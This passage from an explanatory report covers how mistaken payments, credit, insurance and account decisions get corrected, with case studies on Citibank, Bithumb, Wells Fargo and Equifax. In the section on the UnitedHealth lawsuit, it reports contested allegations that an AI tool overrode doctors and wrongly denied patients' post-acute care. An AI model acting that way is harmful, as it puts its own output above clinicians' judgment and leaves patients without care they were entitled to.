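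The latest dashboard from the regulator, PSR (2026), covers claims closed up to 31 March 2026. In the first 18 months, victims received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified, including £249.6 million in the last 12 of those months. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

The dashboard has no figure for money recovered from fraudsters. The £316 million therefore measures how well the rules protect victims, but not how much stolen money came back. The 88% could be the same even if banks had recovered nothing and paid every refund themselves.

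The percentage also leaves out many people who asked for help, because only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. The dashboard excludes international payments and payments between two accounts at the same bank. UK Finance, whose figures include business and international payments, adds that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, so their claims can take a long time to appear.

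About £43 million of losses in qualifying claims went unreimbursed, some of it because of excesses and the cap. When the regulator set the cap at £85,000, it expected that amount to cover more than 99% of claims, according to FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement*. That percentage counts claims rather than money lost. Someone who loses £200,000 of her pension makes only one claim and could be £115,000 short. Her bank can choose to pay more, and she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if she thinks it should have stopped the payments.

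The regulator has seen no sign that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, and it seems unlikely that many people would follow a fraudster's instructions because they expected a refund. The refund requirement gave firms stronger incentives to invest in prevention, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *payment fraud falls by 73m following psr reimbursement scheme* (2026). The same research found that outcomes for victims remain inconsistent because of the limits and exceptions. The regulator plans a formal consultation in December 2026.

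### Citibank's $894 million mistake

Mistaken payments raise a different question, because the recipient is usually honest and may believe the money is hers. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon because of human error in ordinary software. The fullest account of the mistake is *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

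Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to pay them $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

Staff had to enter the internal account's number in three fields to divert the principal, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only one. Two others reviewed his work, but this added little because they shared his mistaken belief that one field was enough. A warning then appeared that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the employee who saw the warning clicked "yes".

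Citibank found the error the next morning and began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten other managers, holding about $500 million, refused. They had good reason to want to keep the money, because Revlon was in deep financial trouble, it did not have to repay the loan for another three years, and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank sued within days, and the court barred the ten managers from moving the money while the case continued.

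New York law normally requires a recipient to return a mistaken payment, unless she has acted in reliance on it in a way that would make repayment unjust. Under an exception called *discharge for value*, a creditor can keep the money if it pays off a valid debt, she did not cause the mistake by misrepresenting anything, and she had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court adopted this exception in 1991, in *Banque Worms*, so that creditors would not have to wonder whether a payment might be revoked.

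In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Justia), partly because the payments matched to the penny the principal and interest they were owed. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to assume that Citibank had made a mistake of nearly $1 billion. But he followed *Banque Worms* somewhat reluctantly, noting that Citibank had reported the mistake within a day and that there was no evidence the lenders had relied on the money in the meantime.

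The appeals court set this ruling aside in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to be repaid. In *Banque Worms*, the debt was already due. The managers could have called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the unexpected payment, but none of them did.

By December 2022, Citibank had reached an agreement with all ten lenders and about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned, according to Insurance Journal (2022). *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*, in American Banker, reported that the last holdouts then agreed to return their share. Citibank had started asking for the money within a day, but getting it back took more than two years. Winning might have been worth much less if the lenders had been free to spend the money during the case.

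The appeals court's reading is better for ordinary payments. A creditor who receives what she is owed on the day it is due should be able to spend it without investigating, but if a company sends her three years' worth of repayments early and probably can't afford them, it is little trouble for her to call and check.

Courts elsewhere can reach a different result even when the debt is due. In a 1980 English case, *Barclays Bank v Simms*, a customer had told its bank to stop a £24,000 cheque, but the bank paid it by mistake. The court let the bank recover the money because the bank had paid without the customer's authority, so the payment had not discharged the debt. If a bank's software ignores a customer's instruction to stop a payment, whether the recipient can keep the money may therefore depend on which country's law applies.

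### Why a confirmed crypto transfer can't be recalled

A court can still order someone who received bitcoin to repay it, but no bank or operator can reverse the payment. Thousands of computers around the world keep copies of the *blockchain*, the ledger that records who owns which coins. To send bitcoin, the owner uses a private key (a secret number) to sign an instruction that assigns the coins to another address. Computers called miners collect these instructions into blocks and add a new block to the ledger about every ten minutes.

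Before a Bitcoin transfer enters a block, the sender can sometimes replace it by sending a conflicting one with a higher fee. Once the transfer is in a block, each new block makes it harder to reverse. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone altering an old transfer would also have to rebuild every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. Businesses often wait for six blocks, about an hour, before they treat a large payment as safe.

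Only someone with the recipient's private key can send back a cryptocurrency payment. If the sender mistypes the address and it passes the software's checks, there may be no one who has that key. A blockchain's users can agree to change its ledger, as most of Ethereum's did in 2016 after a theft of about 3.6 million of its coins, though some refused and kept the original ledger running. A bank customer who lost £2,000 could not expect a whole network to change its ledger for her.

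The issuers of some crypto-assets have more control over them. A *stablecoin* is a token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens at a particular address, and a 2025 US law requires issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens. A freeze alone does not return anything to the sender. The issuer also has to destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to her, and the original transfer stays on the record. If the recipient has already exchanged the tokens for bitcoin, freezing his address does not help her.

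Many crypto customers never use the blockchain directly. They keep their assets with an exchange, which holds the coins in its own wallets and records each customer's balance in an internal database. When two customers trade, the exchange changes their balances in that database. It can correct a wrong entry much as a bank can, until the customer withdraws the coins to her own wallet.

### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

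In February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb had to correct its internal ledger after a typing error, not an AI failure. It had meant to give out 620,000 won (about $420) in prizes, but an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb therefore credited 249 users with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026).

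Bithumb credited users with 620,000 bitcoins, but its ledger had shown only about 46,000 in total before the mistake. A simple check against its holdings would have blocked the payout. The credits went through because Bithumb was only changing numbers in a database. If it had tried to send the bitcoins over the blockchain, most of the transfers would have failed.

The error happened at about 7 p.m., and Bithumb noticed it 20 minutes later. It began blocking trades and withdrawals 15 minutes after that and finished by about 7:40, according to *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*, a report on the Turkish news site Haberler. Bithumb recovered 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7%, by correcting accounts and through voluntary returns.

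Users had already sold the other 1,788 bitcoins. The buyers were other customers who had paid in good faith, so Bithumb pursued the sellers. It had recovered 93% of the amount sold by that weekend and all but about 7 bitcoins by 10 March.

Four users refused to pay, and Bithumb sued them that month. It has won three of the cases at first instance, for about 5 million, 194 million and 14.8 million won, according to *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report. The fourth and largest claim, for about 500 million won (roughly $340,000 at February's exchange rate), has a hearing on 24 November.

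The claims rest on Article 741 of South Korea's Civil Act, which requires anyone who gains at another's expense without legal grounds to return the gain. The users have a weaker case than Revlon's lenders, who were at least owed the money eventually. Bithumb had announced prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Was there even a crime here?*, 2026), so nobody could reasonably have thought that thousands of bitcoins were the prize. Criminal charges would be less certain, because in 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court acquitted a man who had moved bitcoin he received by mistake, ruling that it did not count as property under the criminal law on embezzlement.

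Other customers also lost money. As recipients sold, the price on Bithumb briefly fell about 17% below the wider market, and some customers panicked and sold too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion* (2026) reports that Bithumb offered to pay them the full price difference plus 10%. Bithumb did not propose to cancel their trades. It has since paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to data given to a member of parliament and reported in Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026).

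South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) then inspected the five main exchanges. Three of them compared their ledgers with the coins in their wallets only once every 24 hours, and their kill switches were inadequate, according to the FSC's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The FSC decided to require a comparison every five minutes, with an automatic halt if the gap is large. This could have stopped trading at Bithumb by about 7:05 instead of 7:40, probably before users had sold most of the 1,788 bitcoins.

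The regulator also wants software to block any payout whose unit or amount doesn't match the plan, which would have prevented the episode. For losses that still occur, FSC (2026) proposed making exchanges strictly liable for errors in their data-processing systems. A customer who sold at the bottom of the fall would then have a right to compensation without proving that the exchange had been careless.

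## Can a wrong credit, insurance or account-closure decision be put right?

A lender that wrongly refuses a loan can reverse its decision in minutes because it doesn't have to recall any money. An insurer that has denied a claim or a bank that has closed an account can reverse its decision just as quickly. But these mistakes can go unnoticed for so long that the customer has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, gone without care or lost a house.

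### Asking the lender to reconsider

Suppose a woman applies for a £10,000 loan at 7.9% to buy a car. The lender's cut-off score is 400 and she scores 380, because her credit file shows an unpaid £240 phone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender's system refuses her within seconds.

A UK lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency must tell the applicant so and name the agency. A US lender must also disclose the score it used, and the applicant has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of their file. Most lenders will look at a refusal again if the applicant asks, and UK applicants can insist on human intervention if software alone made the decision.

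An employee who reviews the case can correct the lender's own mistakes immediately. If the lender recorded an applicant's monthly pay of £2,400 as her annual pay, the employee can change the figure and run the model again. The employee may also have authority to approve people who score just below the cut-off. But UK lenders must check that a borrower can afford the loan, so the employee can't approve one simply to apologise for a mistake.

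The phone bill is harder to deal with because it is in the agency's file, which the reviewer can't change. He could take her word that she doesn't owe the £240, but an applicant who did owe it might say the same. He will probably ask her to get the file corrected first.

### Correcting the credit file

The false debt is in the phone company's records, in the files of up to three main UK credit reference agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) and in the copy the lender took when she applied. She should contact the phone company as well as the agencies, because it sends them regular updates and the next update could put the debt back on a corrected file.

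Under the UK's Consumer Credit Act, a credit reference agency has 28 days to tell a customer who disputes an entry in their file whether it has removed the entry, changed it or done nothing. US agencies generally have 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the customer sends more information during that time, and they must delete an entry they can't verify.

The agency usually asks the phone company whether the debt is hers. If the company only checks its own records, which contain the mistake, it will confirm the debt. She needs evidence from somewhere else, such as proof that she never lived at the address on the bills.

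If a credit agency won't change an entry that a customer disputes, she can add a note to her file. The note can be up to 200 words in the UK, while US agencies can limit it to 100. Conventional scoring models don't use the note, but UK lenders usually pass an application with one to an employee for review, which slows the application down.

A month is too long to wait for a correction for someone about to buy a house. US mortgage lenders can pay for a "rapid rescore", in which the credit agency updates the file within days of receiving proof, but borrowers can't order one themselves. A rapid rescore also wouldn't help if the file was right but the agency's software calculated the wrong score from it, as Equifax's did in 2022.

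### What a corrected file leaves behind

Correcting a credit file does not reopen a refused application. In the US, the customer can ask the credit reporting agency to send the correction to lenders that received the file in the past six months, but those lenders don't have to act on it.

Each full application also leaves a search mark, which other lenders can see for a year or two. The agency will usually keep the mark, since she did apply. If she applied to three more lenders after the refusal, she now has four marks, and a scoring model may treat them as a sign that she is short of money.

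Suppose one of those lenders offered her the £10,000 at 19.9% over five years, and she took it because she needed the car for work. She would pay about £255 a month instead of £201, or roughly £3,270 extra in total.

If the agencies correct her file after six months, she can refinance at 7.9%. By then she has paid £327 more than she would have on the cheaper loan and still owes £195 more. UK law also lets her existing lender charge up to 1% of a large early repayment, or about £94. Her total loss is about £615, most of which she would have avoided if the correction had taken one month instead of six.

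No rule makes anyone pay her the £615 automatically. The first lender relied on the file in good faith, so her best claim is probably against the phone company. She would have to prove that its mistake caused the refusal.

A Scottish customer, Richard Durkin, spent years on such a claim. In 1998 he returned a laptop the day after buying it on credit, but the lender, HFC Bank, insisted that he still owed the money and reported him to the credit agencies. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the bank had been careless and awarded him £8,000 for the damage to his credit. A lower court had awarded much more, mostly for a house in Spain he said he had been unable to buy, but he lost that part on appeal. The bank had misjudged its legal position, and AI was not involved.

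### When the customer can change her mind

A lender can also wrongly approve somebody, or a firm's software can match a customer with the wrong product. For a short time, many customers can withdraw without showing that anyone made a mistake.

| Product | Time to withdraw | What happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumer loan not secured on property | 14 days | She repays the loan with interest to that date | She can repay early, sometimes for a charge |
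| UK car or home insurance | 14 days | The insurer refunds the premium, less a charge for cover already given | She can usually cancel for a fee |
| UK life insurance | 30 days | The insurer refunds the premium | She can stop paying, and the cover ends |
| UK pension annuity | 30 days | The insurer returns the money to a pension | She can't cancel |
| US loan from a new lender secured on a home she already owns | 3 business days, or up to 3 years if the lender left out required information | The lender gives up its claim on the home and she returns the money | She can repay early, sometimes for a charge |

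These rights have limits. A borrower who withdraws from a loan that the lender paid directly to a car dealer may still have to keep and pay for the car. The US right doesn't cover a mortgage used to buy a home, and even the three-year right ends early if the borrower sells the property.

Two weeks is long enough to notice a wrong interest rate, but a borrower who can't afford her £5,000 loan may not realise until the fourth payment. She then has to complain that the lender should never have approved her. If the Financial Ombudsman Service agrees, it usually tells the lender to remove the interest and charges, so she repays only what she borrowed, and to delete any bad marks from her credit file. This largely undoes the loan, but she still has to repay the £5,000, which she may have already spent.

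An annuity is much harder to reverse. The customer gives an insurer her pension savings, say £100,000, and receives an income for life, say £7,000 a year. People who die early help pay for those who live to 95. If buyers could cancel, those who learned they were seriously ill would ask for their money back, and the insurer would have to pay everyone else less. The UK government planned to let pensioners sell their annuities to other firms from 2017 but dropped the idea in October 2016, partly because it doubted sellers would get a fair price.

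A firm can still correct some annuity mistakes without cancelling the contract. If an insurer's software skips the health questions, a customer with a heart condition might get £7,000 a year instead of the £8,400 she was entitled to. If she finds out after four years, the insurer can pay her the £5,600 she missed and raise her income by £1,400 a year for life. The FCA fined Prudential £23.9 million in 2019 because its staff had failed to make sure customers knew they might get a better income elsewhere if they were in poor health. By then Prudential had offered about £110 million in redress.

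Extra income may not help a customer who should never have bought an annuity. Suppose she wanted to leave money to her husband, but the software chose an annuity that ends at her death, and she dies in the second year. The insurer would have to compensate him for an income he never had.

### Denied claims and cancelled policies

An insurer can often reverse a policy cancellation more fully than a bank can reverse a payment, because it can backdate the cover. In the earlier kitchen fire example, if the insurer accepts that it had no right to cancel, it can treat the policy as if it had never stopped and pay for the kitchen. No third party can prevent this, and only the insurer loses money.

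Backdating a reinstated insurance policy can't undo what other people did while it appeared to have ended. British police can seize a car that the national database shows as uninsured, and backdating the policy won't repay what the owner spent on taxis to work. Later insurers may also ask whether an insurer has ever cancelled her policy. Without written confirmation that the cancellation was a mistake, she might have to either disclose it and pay more, or leave it out and risk being accused of lying.

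An insurer can reverse a denied claim by paying it. That works well if the customer could afford to wait. In the 1980s, vandals wrecked machinery belonging to a British businessman named Sprung. His insurer refused to pay, and his business failed because he couldn't afford the repairs. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1996 that he could recover the insured loss and interest but nothing for the loss of his business, because English law did not allow damages for late payment of a claim.

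Parliament changed the law for policies made from 4 May 2017. Insurers must now pay valid claims within a reasonable time, and a customer can seek damages if late payment causes further loss. The customer generally has only a year after the insurer pays the claim to sue for those damages. An insurer that had reasonable grounds to dispute the claim may escape liability for the delay, so a customer like Sprung could still lose.

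### What a US lawsuit has and hasn't shown about automated denials

A late insurance payment for medical care may not help the patient at all. This is the problem behind *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action pending in a federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people, and needed post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

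The plaintiffs' main allegation is that UnitedHealth improperly handed the review of claims to nH Predict, an AI tool that estimates how long a patient will need care (*Joint Status Report*, 2025). They say the tool overrode doctors' decisions and that families had to pay for care themselves (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's Payer Issues). The company denies this. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a statement that allegations of the tool being used to make adverse coverage decisions "are false".

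No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 but let the plaintiffs pursue a claim for breach of contract. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The case may depend on who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth could lose even if the tool's estimates were good.

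The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials. Even if this is true, it isn't the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. At least 18 of the denials were wrong, but the appeals are very weak evidence about the other 980.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents about its use of the tool. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the order as a sign that such cases are gaining traction. The documents may eventually show how often employees departed from the tool's estimates, but in May the court was still moving the deadlines for evidence and class certification (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order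 Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

Two of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, have died while the case continues. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, named them as plaintiffs. By September, the company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) listed representatives of their estates instead. If the plaintiffs win, families that paid for care can get their money back, but a patient who went home too early and never recovered the ability to walk can't get back the missed weeks of therapy.

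The plaintiffs also want compensation for the premiums, arguing in their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that customers paid too much for their plans, given the alleged misconduct. The overpayment would be easier to calculate for a large group than the effect of missed care on each patient, but this compensation wouldn't cover what happened to people's health.

### Closed accounts

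Since 28 April 2026, UK customers have had stronger rights when a bank closes their account, but generally only if they opened it on or after that date. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the bank must give these customers at least 90 days' notice, explain its reasons in enough detail for them to understand the decision, and tell them how to complain to the bank and the ombudsman. The minimum notice for older accounts is still two months. A customer who has been with her bank since 2009 therefore has weaker rights than one who joined last month, which is hard to justify.

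The bank doesn't have to give notice at all if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it can't complete its identity checks. If the customer gave false information when opening the account or has threatened staff, the bank must still explain its decision but doesn't have to wait 90 days. Any conflicting legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, overrides the notice rules.

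These exceptions cover many of the closures likely to involve a fraud model. Suppose a student receives £900 from three friends for a holiday cottage and sends it to the owner the same day. The bank's model wrongly classifies him as a *money mule*, someone who passes on stolen money for criminals. If the bank has reasonable grounds for suspicion, it can close his account without notice, and he may not get an explanation, even though wrongly suspected customers need one most.

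The regulations don't give a customer the right to have a wrongly closed account reopened. The bank can usually reopen it or give the customer a new one, and the ombudsman can order compensation. If the new account has a different number, the customer has to give that number to their employer and set up their regular payments again.

The Wells Fargo freezes described earlier often ended in closure. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) required a small remedy of at least $150 for each affected customer or group of joint owners. It also says the automated system identified accounts for employees to review, so employees may have looked at many of these accounts before the bank froze them.

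### Fraud markers

The student has a bigger problem if the bank shares its suspicion with other firms. Many UK banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies belong to Cifas, a non-profit that runs a shared fraud database. A member can file a marker against someone it believes has committed fraud, and the marker can stay for up to six years. The member is supposed to have enough evidence to confidently report the case to the police, so a model's score alone shouldn't be sufficient.

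Other Cifas members can see the marker when he applies for an account, a loan or a phone contract. Cifas's rules don't allow them to refuse him automatically because of it, but a busy employee may not look much further. A second bank might also close an account he already has, which could leave him with nowhere to receive his wages.

To get the marker removed, he first complains to the bank that filed it and can then ask Cifas to review the case. He can also go to the ombudsman, which can tell the bank to remove it. Messages from the friends and a receipt from the cottage's owner would be good evidence. But he may not know he needs them, because people often discover a marker only after they have been refused several times and have requested their own data.

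Removing the marker corrects the shared record but doesn't reverse decisions other firms have already based on it. The student has to approach the second bank and the phone company himself. A careful bank would give him a letter saying it had filed the marker by mistake, so he wouldn't have to prove his innocence to each of them.

### Wells Fargo's loan-modification error

Hundreds of Wells Fargo customers lost their homes after the bank's software wrongly calculated that they did not qualify for mortgage help. The software was an ordinary calculation tool with wrong formulas, not AI.

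After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government paid mortgage companies to offer struggling borrowers a *loan modification*, which changes the loan's terms so the borrower can afford the payments. Wells Fargo used a tool to decide who qualified. One input was the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, in which a lender takes and sells a borrower's home.

The tool overstated these legal fees. Borrowers later alleged that it should have capped the fees at the programme's maximum but instead added that maximum to the actual fees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022). If a borrower's actual fees were $1,200 and the maximum was $2,000, the tool would have counted $3,200. The extra $2,000 could cause the tool to reject someone who only just qualified.

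Borrowers had little chance of spotting this error. Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018) says the bank never charged them the incorrect fees, so the wrong figure wouldn't have appeared as a charge on a bill.

The CFPB found that the bank learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation, but found in March 2018 that the error was still causing it not to offer some borrowers modifications. It introduced new controls at the end of April. The bank consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying these findings.

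Its count of the people affected kept rising:

| When | Wrongly denied or not offered help | Lost their homes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018, first disclosure | About 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018, quarterly report | About 870 | About 545 |
| Class settlements, 2020 and 2022 | – | 505, then 741 more |
| December 2022, CFPB order | About 3,200 accounts | Included in the 3,200 |

The first row comes from Fortune (2018). The figures of 870 and 545 are the best known, but they were far too low. The bank had described them as "subject to final validation". Shortly after a court approved the first settlement in October 2020, the bank identified 741 more borrowers who had lost their homes, for a total of 1,246 across the two groups.

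### What the borrowers received

Alicia Hernandez owned a condominium in New Jersey. The bank refused her a trial mortgage modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it sent her a letter explaining that a miscalculation had caused the refusal, with a cheque for about $15,000. Most cheques to affected customers were for $5,000 to $15,000, and the bank also offered free mediation. Hernandez sued the same year.

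In June 2019 the judge rejected the borrowers' contract claim because their loan agreements didn't mention modifications and allowed the bank to foreclose if they failed to catch up. He let them continue two months later, after they had added more facts. Wells Fargo said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018). This is partly fair, since some borrowers would have fallen behind again even with a modification, but because of the bank's mistake nobody can now tell which ones.

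The settlements handled this uncertainty with a formula. Each borrower's total, including the bank's first cheque, would be 38% of the unpaid loan, with a reduction of 5% for every six months she had been behind on payments. Someone who owed $150,000 and had already received $15,000 would get another $42,000 before that reduction. In the second settlement, these payments ranged from $14,000 to $116,502 and averaged about $22,600.

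Another 104 claims for severe emotional distress paid between $11,400 and $34,420 each. The borrowers' expert estimated the maximum economic loss of the first 505 borrowers at $50 million, counting their lost equity and the cost of renting a similar home. Their settlement was worth $18.5 million, including legal fees.

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021) describes a separate $12 million settlement over the same error. It covered roughly 1,830 people, according to *Wells Fargo Mortgage Modification Glitch Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms involved. The CFPB put the bank's remediation for all 3,200 accounts at about $77.2 million, an average of roughly $24,000 per account. The order's $1.7 billion penalty also covered many other failures, and the bank paid it to the CFPB rather than to these borrowers.

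Some people could no longer receive anything. In the second group, notices to 52 borrowers came back undelivered, and at least 21 of those borrowers appeared to have died with no known next of kin.

### Why the buyer usually keeps the house

Suppose a bank forecloses on a house in 2015 and sells it at auction to a couple with children, who take out a mortgage and put in a new kitchen. In 2018 the bank discovers that the previous owner should have received a loan modification. To give her the house back, a court would have to evict a family that did nothing wrong, and the family's lender would lose the property that secures its loan.

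The law generally protects a buyer who paid a fair price and didn't know about the mistake. In England, under the Law of Property Act 1925, the buyer's title stands even if the lender used its power of sale improperly, and the former owner's remedy is damages from the lender. Many US states reach a similar result by distinguishing *void* sales from *voidable* ones. A sale is void if the lender had no power to sell, for example because someone forged the mortgage, and then even an innocent buyer can lose the house. A court can cancel a voidable sale only while the lender, or a buyer who knew of the problem, still holds the property. A wrong modification decision would usually make a sale voidable at most, because the borrower was behind on her payments.

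This rule also helps other borrowers in trouble. If bidders feared losing a house three years after buying it, they would offer less. A borrower who owed $150,000 on a house worth $180,000 might then get nothing from the sale instead of $30,000.

The former owner has a better chance of getting the house back if the bank bought it at its own auction and still owns it. The bank can then transfer the house back to her and restore the loan on the modified terms. Some US states also give a borrower a limited time after the sale to buy the house back, but she has to pay the full price, and someone who couldn't pay her mortgage can rarely raise that much.

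The CFPB's order takes a similar approach to cars that Wells Fargo wrongly repossessed. Each customer gets $1,500 for transport and $2,500 for other expenses. If the bank sold the car, the buyer keeps it, and the bank pays the customer any difference between the sale price and a higher market value. For a $9,000 car that sold for $6,500 at auction, that adds another $2,500.

A hold before the sale would prevent much of this harm. Since 2014, US rules have generally barred a mortgage company from completing a foreclosure sale while it is considering a full application for help that arrived more than 37 days before the sale. Borrowers who apply early enough can also appeal a refusal to modify their loan, and different staff must review the appeal. But at Wells Fargo, different staff using the same tool would have got the same wrong answer, so the reviewer also needs to check the calculation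 by another method.

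## How is an error corrected after it has reached thousands of customers?

If one customer disputes a refusal, an employee can look for the mistake in that customer's file, but when a fault has affected thousands of people, the firm has to find them all and work out what would have happened to each of them without it. Firms did this kind of remediation long before they used AI, and the steps are much the same now, although AI makes some of them harder.

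### Rerunning 10,000 applications

Suppose a lender updates its software on 3 March. From then on, the system uses the average rent in an applicant's postcode instead of the rent she actually pays. A tenant with a cheap room in an expensive district now looks poorer than she is, and one with an expensive flat in a cheap district looks richer. A later update happens to remove the fault at the end of April, and an employee discovers it 18 months afterwards. (If the fault were still there, the lender would have to stop the system first.)

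The lender first works out when the error started and stopped by comparing, day by day, the rent on each application form with the rent the model used. This is safer than relying on the date of the update, which is only a rough guide because the update may have reached some servers later than others.

Next the lender lists everyone who was exposed to the error, 10,000 applicants in all. The list should include people it approved, who may be paying too much, and people who saw a quote and gave up. It also needs to check whether any other system used the same rent figure, for instance to set credit limits.

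For each applicant, the lender then reruns the original decision with the same model version, cut-off score and price list, changing only the rent. It must also use the credit file from the day of that decision. A new copy would include the extra searches and the expensive loan that followed a wrongful refusal, which would make the refusal look more justified.

Before correcting anything, the lender should run the rebuilt system with the wrong rents. If that reproduces 9,990 of the 10,000 original decisions, the rebuild is probably sound, and an employee can examine the other ten. The lender then puts in the right rents and runs it again. This time 600 outcomes change:

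| What happened | What should have happened | People | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, then borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate | Approved | 170 | Replace the loan and pay the extra cost |
| Refused, then borrowed elsewhere at the same rate or less | Approved | 40 | Correct the record and pay for wasted time |
| Refused, and did not borrow | Approved | 220 | Offer a loan if it is still affordable, and ask what the refusal cost |
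| Approved at too high a rate | Approved at a lower rate | 110 | Cut the rate and refund the difference |
| Approved | Refused | 60 | Check whether they are coping, and remove interest if they can't afford the loan |

The lender can't learn from the rerun which of the 430 wrongly refused applicants borrowed elsewhere. It has to write and ask them, and some will have moved or will think the letter is a scam.

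Cases that an employee decided are harder to correct. If a low score made an underwriter more suspicious of somebody's payslips, the lender can't tell from the corrected score what the underwriter would otherwise have thought. A fair lender would count the applicant as wrongly refused if its staff usually approved people who had the applicant's corrected score.

Finally, the lender corrects its records and pays. The other 9,400 applicants also need corrected records, because a wrong rent on file could affect their next application.

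### One borrower's loss

One of the 170 is a nurse who applied for a £5,000 loan over three years. The lender would have charged her 9.9% a year, or £160.11 a month. After the lender refused her, she borrowed at 29.9%, and she pays £202.65 a month.

By the time the lender finds the error, she has made 18 payments and paid £766 more than she should have. She also owes £308 more, because interest took a larger part of each payment, so her loss is about £1,070. The lender could lend her the £2,677 she would still have owed, at 9.9%, and pay the last £308 of the expensive loan itself. It would then send her the £766, plus about £27 if it adds 5% simple interest. This assumes that the other lender charges nothing for early repayment.

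The calculation covers only the price of credit, not the evenings she spent on other applications, any overdraft fee she paid because £43 more left her account each month, or the effect of an expensive loan on her credit file. It also assumes she would have accepted the first lender's offer, which is likely but not certain.

The 220 people who didn't borrow at all have no second interest rate to compare, so their loss under this method is zero. But one of them may have needed the money for a van and turned down work for months without it.

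### Equifax's wrong scores in 2022

The US credit agency Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022 because of an error in ordinary software. On 17 March it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. The new code measured inputs that depend on dates, such as those about late card payments, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB described the error in a January 2025 order, to which Equifax consented without admitting or denying the findings.

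According to the order, Equifax scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) had said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a Wall Street Journal report that scores moved in both directions, so both figures can be right. Some people presumably got better terms than they should have.

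Equifax says the problem ended on 6 April, but the CFPB says 8 April. If the server scored about the same number of people each day, the two extra days would increase the number exposed by roughly a tenth.

The credit files were correct throughout, so Equifax could calculate the right scores from them. It sent these scores to lenders, and corrected data to those that calculate their own. But it couldn't rerun the lending decisions, because each lender has its own rules and may also consider income, savings and other debts.

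A lender could apply the rules it used in March to the corrected score. If an applicant should have passed, the lender could offer her the loan or reduce her rate. It couldn't cancel a loan she had since taken from another lender, and it might never learn that she had rejected its quote because the rate was too high.

According to a U.S. Senate letter to Equifax, one big bank received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of 8 points. A swing of that size matters only near a threshold. If the cut-off is 660, an 8-point drop would fail an applicant who should score 664 but not one who should score 700.

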